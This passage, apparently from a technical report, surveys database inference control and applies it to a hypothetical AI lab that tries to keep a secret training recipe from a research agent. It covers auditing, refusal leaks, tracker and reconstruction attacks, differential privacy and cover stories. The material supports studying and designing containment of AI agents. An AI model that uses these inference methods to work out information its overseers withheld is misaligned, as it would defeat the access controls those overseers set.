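In the example lab, the protected fact might be whether each run used the recipe from compartment P. Counts over arbitrary lists of runs would be hard to audit, but counts over unbroken stretches of the launch calendar would be easy, because an efficient algorithm exists when the records can be ordered so that every query covers a consecutive block. A more cautious test never misses a disclosure but may flag harmless queries. It checks whether every record has a partner with the opposite value that appears in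 exactly the same queries. If so, swapping the partners' values would leave every answer unchanged, so no value is exposed. The hardness results concern the worst case, and an auditor might still be able to handle most of the queries a laboratory receives.

### What a refusal reveals

For totals, the auditor can tell whether a query is safe from the rows alone, without looking at the scores. For maxima, safety also depends on the answer. Suppose a user asks for the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃, receives the answer 5, and then asks for the larger of x₁ and x₂. If that is also 5, the auditor can safely say so, because x₃ could still be anything up to 5. If it is less than 5, answering would reveal that x₃ is 5, so the auditor refuses. But the user knows how the auditor works and can conclude from the refusal that x₃ is 5.

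*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) uncovered this flaw, and its extended version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013). A refusal can be even more revealing when users mix query types. If a user knows that three values add up to 15 and the auditor refuses to give the largest, all three must be 5. The largest can't be below 5, or the total would be too small, and if it were above 5, the answer would not determine any value and the auditor would have released it. Several earlier designs had this weakness, and according to Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, some of them let an attacker compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

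Another of Nissim's examples, which Shmatikov reproduces, shows the danger of leaving refusals out of the history. All values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop users from learning any of them to within about a point. It refuses to give d₁ + d₂, so the user can infer that both values are very close to 0 or both very close to 100, because no other total would narrow them down so far. The auditor then releases d₂ + d₃ = 50, which looks harmless by itself. But that total rules out a d₂ near 100, so d₁ and d₂ must both be near 0, and d₃ must be just under 50.

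According to the survey in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, adding random refusals to hide the meaningful ones may reduce the leak but does not generally prevent it. The auditor would also have to remember each random refusal, or a user could repeat the query until it was answered. Even then, the user could rephrase the query, and depending on the query language, deciding whether two queries are equivalent may be impractical or even impossible.

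### Refusals that users can predict

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as the solution. An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to answer the newest query using only the queries so far and the earlier answers, not the answer to the newest query. The user has the same information and could run the same program to predict each decision, so a refusal can't reveal anything new about the data. The auditor can then leave refused queries out of its later calculations.

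The linear-algebra audit for totals already meets this condition, because it uses only the rows. For maxima, the auditor has to check every answer consistent with the history and refuse if any of them would expose a value. After revealing that the largest of the three values is 5, it always refuses to give the larger of x₁ and x₂, since that answer could be below 5, which would expose x₃. The user learns nothing from the refusal, because the auditor would have refused whatever the true answer was.

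The auditor now also refuses queries it could have answered safely. If each of the three values is equally likely to be the largest, then two times out of three the larger of x₁ and x₂ is 5, which the auditor could have given safely. In the example with the total of 15, the auditor refuses to give the largest value even when that value is 9 and would have exposed nothing.

For yes/no data, a simulatable auditor that must prevent all exact disclosure has to refuse every count from the start. Any count might turn out to be zero or to include the whole group, and either result would reveal every member's value. Shmatikov's slides suggest that an auditor of bounded data should consider the actual values, but then its refusals can leak information again.

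*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes another approach for totals, maxima, minima and several other kinds of query. The auditor calculates everything a user could learn from each refusal and adds it to the history before considering the next query. The calculation requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

Auditing reduces a database's usefulness less when the queries are totals. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) gives an initial analysis of how useful online auditors are. For random totals over a large database, the first refusal is expected only after a number of queries proportional to n, the number of records. This is encouraging because no exact auditor could release more than n − 1 independent totals. However, real users do not ask about random groups. The later survey warns that some general questions,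 such as how many people in a country are HIV-positive, should always get an answer, and an auditor that refused them would be of little use.

### Narrowing a value without revealing it

Agent R's estimate of 76 for run 10 shows why a stricter standard might be needed. Kenthapadi and his co-authors also proposed a probabilistic standard. Before any queries, the user assigns a probability to a protected value lying in a given interval. A set of answers is safe if it multiplies that probability by no more than 1 + λ and no less than 1/(1 + λ). The database owner chooses λ. The condition must hold for every record and for every interval with a reasonable initial probability. If λ is 0.5 and agent R initially sees a 20% chance that run 10 scored above 70, the answers may raise that figure to no higher than 30% or lower it to no lower than about 13%.

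The auditor can apply the standard without looking at the new answer by generating many imaginary databases that agree with all the answers so far. It works out what the new answer would be in each, and how far that answer would shift the user's beliefs. It refuses the query if too many of these answers would shift them too far. This lets the owner keep the probability of a breach below a chosen limit over a fixed number of queries. The method needs a lot of computation for large databases, and existing versions assume that all values come independently from the same known distribution. The lab's runs don't fit this assumption, because run 10 used a different recipe from the others.

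The auditor must also know what the user believes at the start. The survey in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* gives the example of someone convinced that all men are less than a foot tall. Any true statistic about height, even the national average, would overturn that person's beliefs and so count as a massive breach. The usual remedy is to assume that the user and the auditor start from the same general knowledge. That is doubtful for a research agent that has read a great deal about training data. Unlike a census bureau, however, the lab can start a fresh copy of agent R, give it none of the lab's files, and ask it to estimate the score.

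### Users who pool their answers

Like overlap control, an audit that keeps a separate history for each user can't stop users from combining their answers. If three copies of agent R each asked for one of the totals in the three-run table, each history would contain a single harmless row, but together the copies could calculate every score. Adam and Wortmann called the practical value of auditing questionable because it could not account for such collusion, though they thought it too early to abandon the method.

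If the auditor pools all queries into a single history, the three copies share one allowance, and whichever asks third gets the refusal. The survey in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* notes that some users may then receive more than their fair share of refusals, and that the auditor may have to keep a longer history and keep it for more time. With ten runs and a lifetime limit of nine independent totals, a single copy working on a minor task could use up the whole allowance. Each additional run raises that limit by only one.

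The lab could avoid the competition by publishing a fixed list of totals and refusing everything else. It would check the whole list once, assuming that users see all of it, so they would gain nothing by colluding. Users could also predict every refusal. But agent R could no longer ask for comparisons that nobody had thought of in advance, and research often requires them.

### Auditing what an agent reads

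Pooling is easier in a laboratory than in a census bureau, which can't know which members of the public are friends who might share answers. The lab starts every copy of agent R, issues its credentials and runs the systems it reads from, so it can record each file the copies open and merge the records. Those records must also cover the notes and messages the copies leave for one another, and anything they learn from employees. This requirement leads towards keeping a single history for everyone at the open level, instead of one for each agent.

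Even a perfect log of file access may not show everything a reader has learned. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (2025) is about storage systems that can report who has read which values. It argues against an earlier definition of these reports, under which a reader gains access only to the values its read operations explicitly return. An agent that sees a directory listing, a file's size or an error message has learned something without opening the file.

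The larger obstacle is that documents have no fixed rules for how their contents combine. Sums do, so an auditor for totals can test every combination of answers. No comparable procedure exists for a run log, a code comment and a compute booking. Database queries that return records are somewhat closer to file reads. In research on auditing them, the owner defines a forbidden view, such as the list of employees' phone numbers, and the auditor checks whether queries reveal anything about it. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) studies how to decide offline whether a batch of such queries is suspicious, and compares several definitions of "suspicious" that differ in what they detect and how hard they are to check.

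The strictest definition, developed by Miklau and Suciu, is perfect privacy, which requires that the answers leave the probability of every possible version of the forbidden view unchanged. If the presence of each row in the database is independent of every other row, a query violates perfect privacy exactly when there is some possible row whose presence could affect both the query's answer and the forbidden view. The auditor can judge each query separately, so collusion doesn't matter, and refusals reveal nothing because the decision never depends on what is in the database. But checking this criterion is computationally very hard in general, and the definition forbids many queries. If phone numbers are secret, a user may not even ask for the list of employees' names, because its length gives some information about how many phone numbers there are.

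The independence assumption fails in the example lab, where the open scores, bookings and code all depend on the recipe. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* addresses leaks through dependencies between data. It adopts a standard called full deniability, under which users should learn nothing about the sensitive data, rather than merely being unable to reconstruct it exactly. In the lab, a standard that strong would block access to almost everything the recipe has influenced, including the results that agent R is supposed to explain.

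Another approach limits how much information an agent receives, without working out what the agent could infer from it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an AI auditor inspects a private dataset and answers an outsider's questions with True, False, Unsure or Error. Each answer conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of K questions can leak at most 2K bits, even if the outsider manipulates the auditor with hidden instructions. This limit covers anything a failed query reveals, because Error is one of the four answers. It works well against copying long files but poorly against stealing short secrets. A recipe that mixes ten sources, with each share given to the nearest per cent, takes fewer than 67 bits to write down, so 34 answers could convey it. Agent R also could not do much research if it received only answers such as True and False.

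Offline audits can find breaches after the fact, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), which tests language models with fictitious secrets, separates finding a prompt that causes a leak from certifying that no permitted prompt does. Certification has to cover all permitted prompts, including those that a finite audit never tried. If the lab's staff searched a week of agent R's transcripts and found no mention of the recipe, they still could not conclude that agent R was unable to work it out from what it had read.

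### A predictable rule for refusing files

Simulatability transfers to AI agents better than the algebra does. Suppose the lab's file server blocks any run log that mentions the new text filter. If Agent R requests the logs of all ten runs and receives nine, it learns which run used the secret method and that the method left traces in the log. A more detailed error message, such as "requires access to compartment P", would also reveal which team to look at.

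Under a simulatable rule, agent R could predict every refusal from information it already has, such as the published access policy, its own clearance, the type and location of the file, and what it has read before. Labels based on location meet this condition. For example, if the policy assigns everything in the pretraining directory to compartment P, agent R can predict a refusal there. It can't predict refusals this way if someone assigned the labels after reading the contents. For the run logs, the lab would have to block all ten, or release all ten with the same fields removed. Either way, agent R loses harmless details about the nine ordinary runs, much as a user of the cautious maximum audit loses harmless answers.

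The rule must also cover file names and timing. If agent R can list the names of files it may not open, it can infer their contents from names like "math_filter_v2". The server could reply "not found" for forbidden files, as it does for missing ones, and omit forbidden files from search results, though this is closer to lying than to refusing. If staff move a log into compartment P on the day they notice what it contains, agent R can tell which log they moved by comparing the old listing with the new one. Labeling each file by type when it is created would prevent this.

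The lab might prefer a more flexible auditor, such as a language model that reads each requested file alongside agent R's history and judges whether the combination reveals too much. Its refusals would leak information because they would depend on the file's contents. A simulatable version would have to judge without opening the file. Like the auditor that generates imaginary databases, it could draft many plausible versions of the file, based only on what agent R has already seen, and refuse if too many of them would reveal the recipe.

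But a file can contain anything, unlike a total, which is always a number. An auditor that refused a file whenever some conceivable content would be revealing would have to refuse every file. One that considered only plausible content would let through a log into which an employee had pasted the recipe by mistake. A scan of the actual contents would catch that mistake, though Agent R might learn from the rare refusal that the file contained something secret. That would be a much smaller loss than the recipe itself, so the lab would probably do best to combine such a scan with predictable labels.

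## Inexact and false answers, and how much they protect

An auditor whose refusals reveal nothing has to refuse many harmless questions. Researchers therefore studied systems that answer more freely but inexactly, either by computing each figure from a random sample or by adding a random error. Designers of military databases went further and stored plausible falsehoods for uncleared users to find.

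### Answering from a random sample

A tracker needs two groups that differ by exactly one known record. In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, Denning (1980) described a system that prevents users from controlling exactly which records are used to calculate an answer. The system keeps each record in the requested group with a fixed probability p and calculates the frequency or average from the records that remain.

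The same question must always produce the same sample, or the user could repeat it and average the answers. Denning therefore gives each record a random-looking string of bits and turns each query into a pattern that fixes k of its bits. The system drops every record whose string matches the pattern. With k = 4, it drops about one record in sixteen, so the sampling probability p is 0.9375. Two queries about almost identical groups give unrelated patterns, so their samples differ by far more than the one record the user wants to isolate.

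For a frequency over a group of n records, the typical relative error is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

With p = 0.5, this error is 10% for a group of 100 and 33% for a group of nine. With p = 0.9375, it falls to 1% for a group of about 670. Honest users who query large groups therefore lose little accuracy. But a tracker user subtracts one large figure from another to isolate a single record, and an error of a few records in either figure is larger than the difference between them. Denning ran fifty tracker attacks on each of three simulated databases with p = 0.9375. The estimated frequencies were wrong by an average of 222% in a database of 100 records and 759% in one of 1,000.

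Users can still average the error away if they find different ways of asking the same question. "Men over 50" describes the same people as "men over 50, or pregnant men", but the system draws a new sample for it. Denning calculated that a user needs at least about 15n(1 − p)/p such questions to find a frequency to within one record, where n is the size of the group and p is the probability that each record is sampled. With p = 0.5, that means over 450 questions for a group of 30 and over 1,500 for a group of 100. Finding one person's value from averages takes more. In a database of 20,000 people, a user with a tracker covering half of them would need over 85,300 estimates to find the value to within 10%, even at p = 0.9375.

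Denning considered these numbers large enough to stop someone working by hand, but conceded that a computer might generate the queries systematically. The system could counter this by deriving the pattern from the records in the group, so that every description of the same group gave the same sample. But users could still split the group into parts, ask about each part, and combine the answers. Denning thought the system might have to monitor users for this kind of attack.

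The example lab's scoring tool would be an easy target. Suppose it returns averages from samples that keep each run with probability p = 0.9375. If agent R asks about all ten runs and then about runs 1 to 9, there is a 29% chance that neither sample drops anything, and subtraction then gives run 10's exact score of 75. Agent R can't tell when this has happened, but it can split the ten runs into two groups of at least two in 501 ways, and runs 1 to 9 in 246 ways. A short script could ask about both halves of every split in about 1,500 queries and average the results to recover the score to within about half a point.

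### How much noise is too little

Adding a random error to each answer seems simpler than sampling. If the system draws a new error every time, a user can repeat the question and average the errors out. Storing the error and returning the same answer to the same question prevents this, so the user has to combine answers to different questions. For two decades, nobody knew in general how large the errors had to be to protect the data against such combinations.

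In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim settled much of the question of how much protection inexact answers give. They used a database in which each of n records holds a 0 or a 1. A query can name any group of records, and the true answer is the number of 1s in that group. Let E be the largest error in any answer.

Suppose first that a user may ask for the count of 1s in every possible group of records, and that each answer is off by at most E. The user looks for any list of 0s and 1s whose counts are all within E of the answers. Consider the group of records where the true value is 1 but the user's list has a 0. The true count for that group is its size, and the count on the user's list is zero. Both are within E of the same answer, so the group contains at most 2E records. The same holds for records where the true value is 0 but the list has a 1, so the list has at most 4E errors. With 1,000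 records and answers that are off by up to 10, the user gets at least 960 records right.

That attack needs 2ⁿ queries, which is infeasible for 1,000 records. Dinur and Nissim's main result concerns a practical attacker, who asks about a number of random groups proportional to n(log n)² and solves a system of linear constraints. If E grows more slowly than √n, this attacker recovers all but a vanishing fraction of a large database. This works because two lists that disagree on a sizeable share of the records will usually give counts for a random group that differ by on the order of √n, and smaller errors can't hide that difference. Dinur and Nissim also showed that errors only slightly above √n can be enough to protect the data from users with limited computing time.

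Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, reduced the attack to n fixed queries and about n log n steps of calculation. With four records, A, B, C and D, the user asks for A + B, A + C, A + D and the total of all four. Adding the first three answers and subtracting the last leaves 2A. For larger databases, a Fourier transform does the corresponding sum for every record at once. Each result draws on all n answers, so most of the errors cancel, and the user then rounds it to 0 or 1. By their argument, if every answer is off by at most E, at most 36E² records come out wrong. For a table of 65,536 entries with errors of up to 5, that is at most 900 records, or less than 1.4%.

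A system might instead give wildly wrong answers to some questions and good ones to the rest. Dwork and Yekhanin found an attack that still works when just under half the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided the others are nearly exact. It recovers one chosen record at a time, and the number of queries it needs doesn't depend on the size of the database. The user must be able to weight records differently, which the lab's tool would allow if agent R could list the same run several times. The attack also applies to published tables and to synthetic data (invented records that imitate the statistics of real ones). In general, no attack can work once half the answers are wrong, because a system that answered half the questions from the true database and half from its exact opposite would reveal nothing.

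### A limit on what one record can change

These attacks encouraged researchers to look for methods with provable guarantees. The best known is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised method M of answering is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

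Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, changing the value in one record changes the probability of any output only slightly. At ε = 0.1, the change can make an output at most about 1.105 times as likely. A common way to meet this condition is to add random noise whose average size equals the most that one record could change the answer, divided by ε.

The losses add up, so a series of k answers at ε each satisfies the definition at kε. Suppose agent R knows every score except run 10's and thinks there is a 20% chance that run 10 scored above 70. One answer at ε = 0.1 can raise that chance to at most 21.6%. Thirty answers have a combined ε of 3 and could raise it to 83%. More refined accounting makes the total increase more slowly in exchange for a small risk of a larger loss, but some increase is unavoidable. Dwork and Yekhanin note that Dinur and Nissim's result means the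 noise has to grow with the number of questions.

This guarantee solves several problems that the auditors could not. It holds whatever the user already knows, so it doesn't need the closed-world assumption. Planting an eleventh run doesn't help agent R. If copies of the agent pool their answers, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of their separate losses, which the lab can cap with one shared budget. If the budget depends only on the number of questions and their ε, agent R can predict when refusals will start, so it learns nothing about the scores from them.

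The noise makes an average of only ten runs very inaccurate. If scores range from 0 to 100, changing one run can move the average by up to 10 points. At ε = 0.1, the noise would have an average size of 100 points, as wide as the whole scale. In a database of 10,000 runs, its average size would be a tenth of a point.

### When the secret is a fact about the whole

Differential privacy is meant to let people learn general facts, such as whether a drug works, without learning who took it, but a research laboratory often needs to keep the general facts secret too.

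Suppose the example lab now has 2,000 runs. The first thousand used the ordinary recipe and average 60 in mathematics, while the later thousand used the recipe from compartment P and average 75. The scoring tool lets anyone group runs by launch date. One run can move the average of a thousand by at most 0.1 points, so at ε = 0.1 the noise averages one point. Since each run counts towards only one of the two averages, the total ε for releasing both is still 0.1. Agent R requests both averages, subtracts them, and typically gets a difference within two or three points of 15. The noise has protected every individual score, but R has still learned that something the lab changed at that date raised the average by about 15 points.

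Only one of the ten runs, run 10, used the recipe, so hiding that record also hid the effect of the method. If the method works well, the lab will use it in more runs, and that protection will disappear.

*Attribute Privacy* (2020) identifies this gap and warns that facts about a whole dataset may reveal trade secrets and intellectual property even under differential privacy. It also cites several attacks that extract such facts through the public interfaces of machine learning models. One remedy is to treat a group of records as a single record. To hide the change of recipe this way, the lab would have to allow for all thousand later scores changing together, which could move their average by 100 points. At ε = 0.1, the noise would average 1,000 points.

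*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) describes distribution privacy, which requires an output to be almost as likely whichever of several specified distributions produced the data. The noise depends on how far the answer would shift between those distributions. In the paper's tests, such methods made an attack on global properties less accurate while keeping the data much more useful than the group approach did. For the lab, the relevant shift is roughly 15 points, so the noise at ε = 0.1 would average about 150. The two averages would still be useless, which is unavoidable if their difference is the secret. But the lab could release figures that the recipe doesn't affect, such as processor hours per run, with little or no noise.

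The lab has to say in advance which general fact it wants to hide, and accept that agent R can't study that fact or anything closely tied to it. For example, if agent R's task is to explain a rise in mathematics scores, no amount of noise can hide the cause of the rise without making the task impossible.

### Two rows for one fact

MLS databases had a different reason for holding inexact data. Suppose a LOW user tries to fill in a field that looks empty to them but already contains a HIGH value. If the system rejects the entry, the user learns that something is hidden there, but overwriting the field would destroy the HIGH value. The SeaView project kept both values and called this polyinstantiation. The database then holds two or more rows with the same apparent key at different levels, and users see only the rows they are cleared for.

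In the example lab, the register of training runs might contain these two rows:

| Run | Data recipe | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary web text | Open |
| 10 | Filtered mathematical papers | P |

Agent R sees the first row and agent P sees both. The open row may be an honest mistake, an out-of-date entry, or a cover story, which is a falsehood stored deliberately to hide a more sensitive fact. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) give an example of a cover story in an NCSC survey of polyinstantiation. In their example, ground crew cleared to Secret load a flight from Roswell whose real cargo is alien spacecraft debris. The crew can see the cargo's size and weight, and a blank cargo field would make them curious, so the Secret row lists weather balloon debris.

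Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), in *Restricted Polyinstantiation or How to Close Signaling Channels Without Duplicity*, disputed that polyinstantiation amounts to lying. In their example, the starship *Enterprise* has an unclassified destination, Talos, and a secret one, Rigel. Talos might be a cover story or a temporary inconsistency that someone will correct. For owners who want neither a cover story nor an inconsistency, they proposed a special value, "restricted". A cleared user first logs in at the unclassified level and replaces Talos with "restricted", then logs in at the secret level and enters Rigel. Unclassified users can no longer change the field, and they are not told anything false. They can infer that a secret destination exists, but only because a trusted person chose to let them.

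Sometimes the existence of a secret must also be kept secret. *Cover Story Management* (Cuppens and Gabillon, 2014) gives the example of an employee, Dupont, whose salary of 2,000 is secret. If an uncleared user asks for it and the system refuses, the user learns that Dupont has a secret salary. An empty field reveals the same thing if the user knows that all employees have salaries. An owner who can't accept this has to supply a false figure, such as 1,500.

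Cuppens and Gabillon defend cover stories but criticise polyinstantiation as a way to store them. Two rows for Dupont might mean that he really has two salaries. The method can replace a value but can't invent an employee. It also fails when neither label ranks above the other, as with compartments. If P and R each held a different recipe for run 10, someone cleared for both could not tell from the labels which was false. Their alternative is to store an explicit statement, visible only at a higher level, that a particular entry is a cover story.

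Without such a statement, even cleared users can lose track of the truth. Blaustein and colleagues imagine a fleet database after three routine updates. One was made at the wrong level, and another involved a new ship that happens to share a secret ship's name. The result is five rows describing three ships under two names. When an enemy attacks Talos, an officer has to work out which ships are nearby and which entries are cover stories or mistakes.

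### Refusing or lying

Logicians treated the choice between refusing to answer and answering falsely as a mathematical problem. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusals in 1983. *Foundations of secure deductive databases* (Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, 1995) analysed systems that may give false answers, and proved that answering securely with only "yes" and "no" is NP-complete.

Biskup, Seiler and Weibert describe how such a system works in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*. The system keeps a log of what the user presumably knew at the start and every answer so far. Before answering a yes/no question, it adds the true answer to the log and checks whether the log would then imply that at least one of the secrets is true. If so, it returns the opposite answer and records that instead. The method is secure in the sense that, for each secret, there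 is an alternative database in which the secret is false and every answer would have been the same.

A system that never refuses to answer has to protect its secrets in combination as well as one by one. Suppose the lab wants to hide two facts about the recipe, that it includes filtered mathematical papers and that it includes synthetic exercises. Agent R asks whether it includes at least one of them. "Yes" is true and doesn't reveal which. But if agent R then asks about the papers, "yes" reveals the first secret and "no" implies the second. To avoid this, the system has to answer "no" to the original question. As the owner adds secrets, the system has to deny more general truths.

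A system that only refuses has to withhold harmless answers instead, as a cautious auditor does. In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert (2005) show that it must refuse both when the secret is true and when it is false. Their slides also describe a system that can lie or refuse. It replaces a harmful true answer with a safe false one if it can, and refuses, whatever the truth is, when every possible answer would be harmful. In the lab, it could truthfully answer "yes" to the general question and then refuse to discuss the papers.

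The argument that a refusal confirms a secret assumes that the user knows which facts the owner wants to hide. When the user doesn't, refusal has the advantage over lying, according to *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000). A more recent system, described in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024), returns an answer only if every censor that withholds as little as possible would return it. For queries that join conditions only with AND, users can't distinguish a database with secrets from one without them, but this guarantee fails once they may also use OR.

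### What a falsehood costs a research agent

All these logical guarantees depend on the log containing everything the user knows. That assumption might hold reasonably well for a clerk at a terminal, but agent R can run experiments, and the system can't predict their results.

Suppose agent R applies its reinforcement learning method to the base model from run 10, and the lab changes run 10's open score from 75 to 61. The ten scores now add up to 604, and every subtraction gives 61, so trackers are useless. Agent R still has to explain why its method now works better on mathematics. The register shows no improvement in the base model, so agent R may well credit its own method. The lab might then spend months building on an error it caused. Staff cleared for both compartments could correct the error, but only if they noticed that agent R's conclusion rested on the false score. A label on the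 original entry wouldn't automatically carry over into agent R's reports.

Agent R might also test the base model and get 75. It would then have both the true score and a strong hint that someone thought the score worth falsifying. Blaustein and colleagues observe that a cover story usually has to be consistent to work, and keeping it consistent can take real resources. In *Solutions to the Polyinstantiation Problem* (Jajodia and Sandhu, 1994), the *Enterprise* will probably have to do some exploring on Talos to conceal its spying there. To protect the false score, the lab would have to give agent R a weaker base model or a rigged test, and either would damage the research further.

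Adding noise does less harm than a cover story if the lab publishes how large the noise is. Agent R can then calculate how uncertain its conclusion is, and may decide that the data are too poor to support one. The value "restricted" is also safer. If it appeared in the register, agent R could report that part of the improvement might come from something it wasn't allowed to see, and refer the question to someone cleared for both compartments. Agent R already knows that compartment P exists, so the lab has little reason to lie about that. But as with the run logs, the lab would have to treat all ten runs alike.

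## Finding inference channels before access is granted

A cover story fails if users can infer the truth from other data, and sometimes the cover story itself leads them to that data. Leonard Binns of the US Department of Defense gave an example in IFIP (1992), the proceedings of an International Federation for Information Processing conference on database security. An organisation called XYZ specialises in Russian. This fact is confidential, so uncleared users see only that XYZ specialises in languages. To keep this entry useful, the owner includes XYZ's real phone number. An uncleared user looks up the number in the staff phone book, finds an employee named Smith, and sees in the education records that Smith studied Russian, which hints at XYZ's specialty.

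The owner could have found this route before granting anyone access, because the tables and their labels already existed. Many designers of MLS databases therefore searched for inference channels while still choosing the labels. If they could find every channel and close it by relabelling, the ordinary read rule would be enough, without noise, auditors or cover stories.

### What counts as a channel

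Dorothy Denning gave the simplest definition of the inference problem. For each user, the database has a visible part and an invisible part, and there is an inference problem if the user knows anything in the invisible part. This definition describes the failure but doesn't help a designer predict it.

Goguen and Meseguer came closer in 1984, as Ashby and colleagues explain. Here x → y means that someone can infer y from x, where x may be a combination of items. Every item implies itself, and if x → y and y → z, then x → z. A set S is inferentially closed if, whenever x is in S and x → y, y is also in S. E(L) is everything the database may release to a user cleared to level L, and there is an inference problem if E(L) is not inferentially closed. In the salary example, the two tables in E(LOW) together imply who earns what, but that pairing is HIGH and so lies outside E(LOW).

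Goguen and Meseguer did not say which rules of inference the arrow stands for. They could be rules of logic, statistical methods or specialist knowledge, and a set may be closed under one choice but not under another. For most interesting choices, a search for an inference may never end if no such inference exists.

Denning and Matthew Morgenstern replaced the yes/no arrow with a measure. H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, and H(y given x) is the uncertainty that remains once the user knows x. Then

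INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − H(y given x)) / H(y).

Suppose agent P thinks the secret method in compartment R is one of eight, all equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the open run logs narrow these to two equally likely methods, 1 bit remains, and INFER is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Logs that identified the method would score 1, and irrelevant logs would score 0. The ratio alone doesn't show how exposed the secret is, because cutting 1,024 possibilities to 32 scores 0.5, and so does cutting four to two, which leaves far fewer to guess among.

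Denning and Morgenstern admitted two defects in their measure. First, H(y given x) is difficult or impossible to determine. The lab might ask a fresh copy of an agent for its odds, as it might for a probabilistic audit, but the figure would be rough because it would not account for what the agent might later learn from experiments. Second, the measure ignores effort. Anyone can recover most encrypted messages by trying every key, so INFER is 1 for such a message even if the search would take impractically long.

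Morgenstern then used the measure in two directions. A program can start from a core of known facts and work forward to collect everything a user could infer from them, which Morgenstern called the core's sphere of influence. It can also start from a secret and work backward to all the data that contribute to an inference about it. There is an inference channel if any of those data have a label lower than the secret's or incomparable with it. Because incomparable labels are included, a route from agent R's own files to the recipe in compartment P also counts.

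The SRI researchers Garvey, Lunt and Stickel wrote in the proceedings edited by Burns that the forward calculation was appealing in theory but impractical to implement. A user can infer many things from a database, most of them harmless.

### Proofs, assumptions and likelihoods

Garvey, Lunt and Stickel divided channels into three kinds by how firmly the LOW data support the HIGH conclusion. In the IFIP proceedings, they and their colleague Xiaolei Qian illustrated the three kinds with a database of military flights. One table gives each flight's number, departure time and destination, and another gives its number and mission type. Both tables are Unclassified, but the link from a flight's time and destination to its mission is Secret.

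A deductive channel exists when the LOW data in the database are enough to prove the secret. Here, a user only has to match the flight numbers. The designer can prevent this by raising the mission table's classification to Secret.

An abductive channel exists when a user could complete the proof by assuming something not in the database. If a third table lists each flight's cargo, a user who assumes that planes carrying weapons are on war missions can still work out the mission. The assumption may be wrong, but many users would make it.

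A probabilistic channel exists when LOW data let a user infer a secret with more certainty than its owner will accept. For example, an aircraft's fuel load could reveal its probable destination if few destinations needed that amount. The SRI group expected deductive channels to be fairly rare and easy to discover, and the other two kinds to be more common and harder to find.

A program can find abductive channels by working backward from the secret and treating any statement it can't prove as an assumption. For the salary database with start dates, the assumptions would be that the user knows a colleague's name and start date and that few people share that date. The designer then decides how plausible these assumptions are. The program can also give each assumption and proof step a difficulty score. A high total suggests that few users would complete the channel.

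Research agents would need different difficulty ratings for inference steps and assumptions. An agent can take extra steps with very little effort, and can as easily draw assumptions from published machine learning research. Facts that people pick up in the office, such as a colleague's start date, might be harder for an agent to learn than for a clerk.

The group also had to decide which conclusions to treat as leaks. A company president's secret salary of $2,000,000 implies that the president earns more than $50,000, but anyone could guess that. The group therefore counted a violation only when LOW data proved something the owner had explicitly protected. If a laboratory protected the text of its recipe but didn't list "we now train on mathematical papers" as a secret, it would get no warning that its open files revealed this.

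### A second path through a company's tables

Ashby and colleagues illustrate the design of a secure database with an invented research firm, the Acme Technology Company. LOW users may see the company's clients and most of its projects, but the information about which client sponsors which project is HIGH. As in the repaired salary database, the designer puts the pairings in a separate HIGH table, called Client-Project, so LOW users can't use the open tables to match clients to projects.

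The company also keeps Unclassified records of which employees work on which projects. Suppose it later adds a LOW table showing which clients' buildings each employee has a badge to enter. There are now two ways to link a project to a client.

| Path | Tables used | Level of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Project to client | Client-Project | HIGH |
| Project to employee to client | Works-On, Badges | LOW |

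In the IFIP proceedings, Binns set out a method for finding such second paths. Each column becomes a point, and each table links the columns it contains. The program lists the paths between two points that don't repeat a table or column. It labels each path with the highest level of any table on it and all the compartments of those tables. If two paths between the same points have different labels, the program reports a possible channel. Here, the path through employees is LOW and the direct path is HIGH.

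Whether the channel works depends on the data in the tables. If an engineer works on one project and has a badge for one client, a user can connect the two with some confidence. If the engineer has four projects and five badges, the user can only narrow down the possible matches, and some of the badges may date from old projects. A program that checks only the table definitions can't distinguish these cases, so a person has to judge each channel it reports.

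The program may also have to rely on a guess about what the designer wanted to hide. In Binns's example, each grade has a salary, and the designer has classified each employee's grade. But unclassified tables list each employee's job and the minimum grade for each job. Smith is a senior technical analyst, a job that requires at least grade 13, and grade 13 pays 45,000, so Smith must earn at least that much. Nobody had said that Smith's salary was secret, but Binns assumed that the designer had hidden the grades to protect the salaries. Under another researcher's definition, the same tables contained no inference problem. Binns therefore wanted designers to be able to override the program's results.

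Binns proposed two ways to reduce false alarms. One is to estimate the probability that each step identifies a single value, multiply these probabilities along the path, and ignore paths that fall below a threshold. A path of three steps at 0.8 each has a probability of 0.51, so a threshold of 0.6 would exclude it. The other is to ignore long paths, because people are unlikely to notice them. The probability threshold depends on the data and would work much the same way for a research agent. Ignoring long paths would be less safe, because an agent that can read every table definition and try every match in turn is much less likely to miss them.

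### What the tools found and missed

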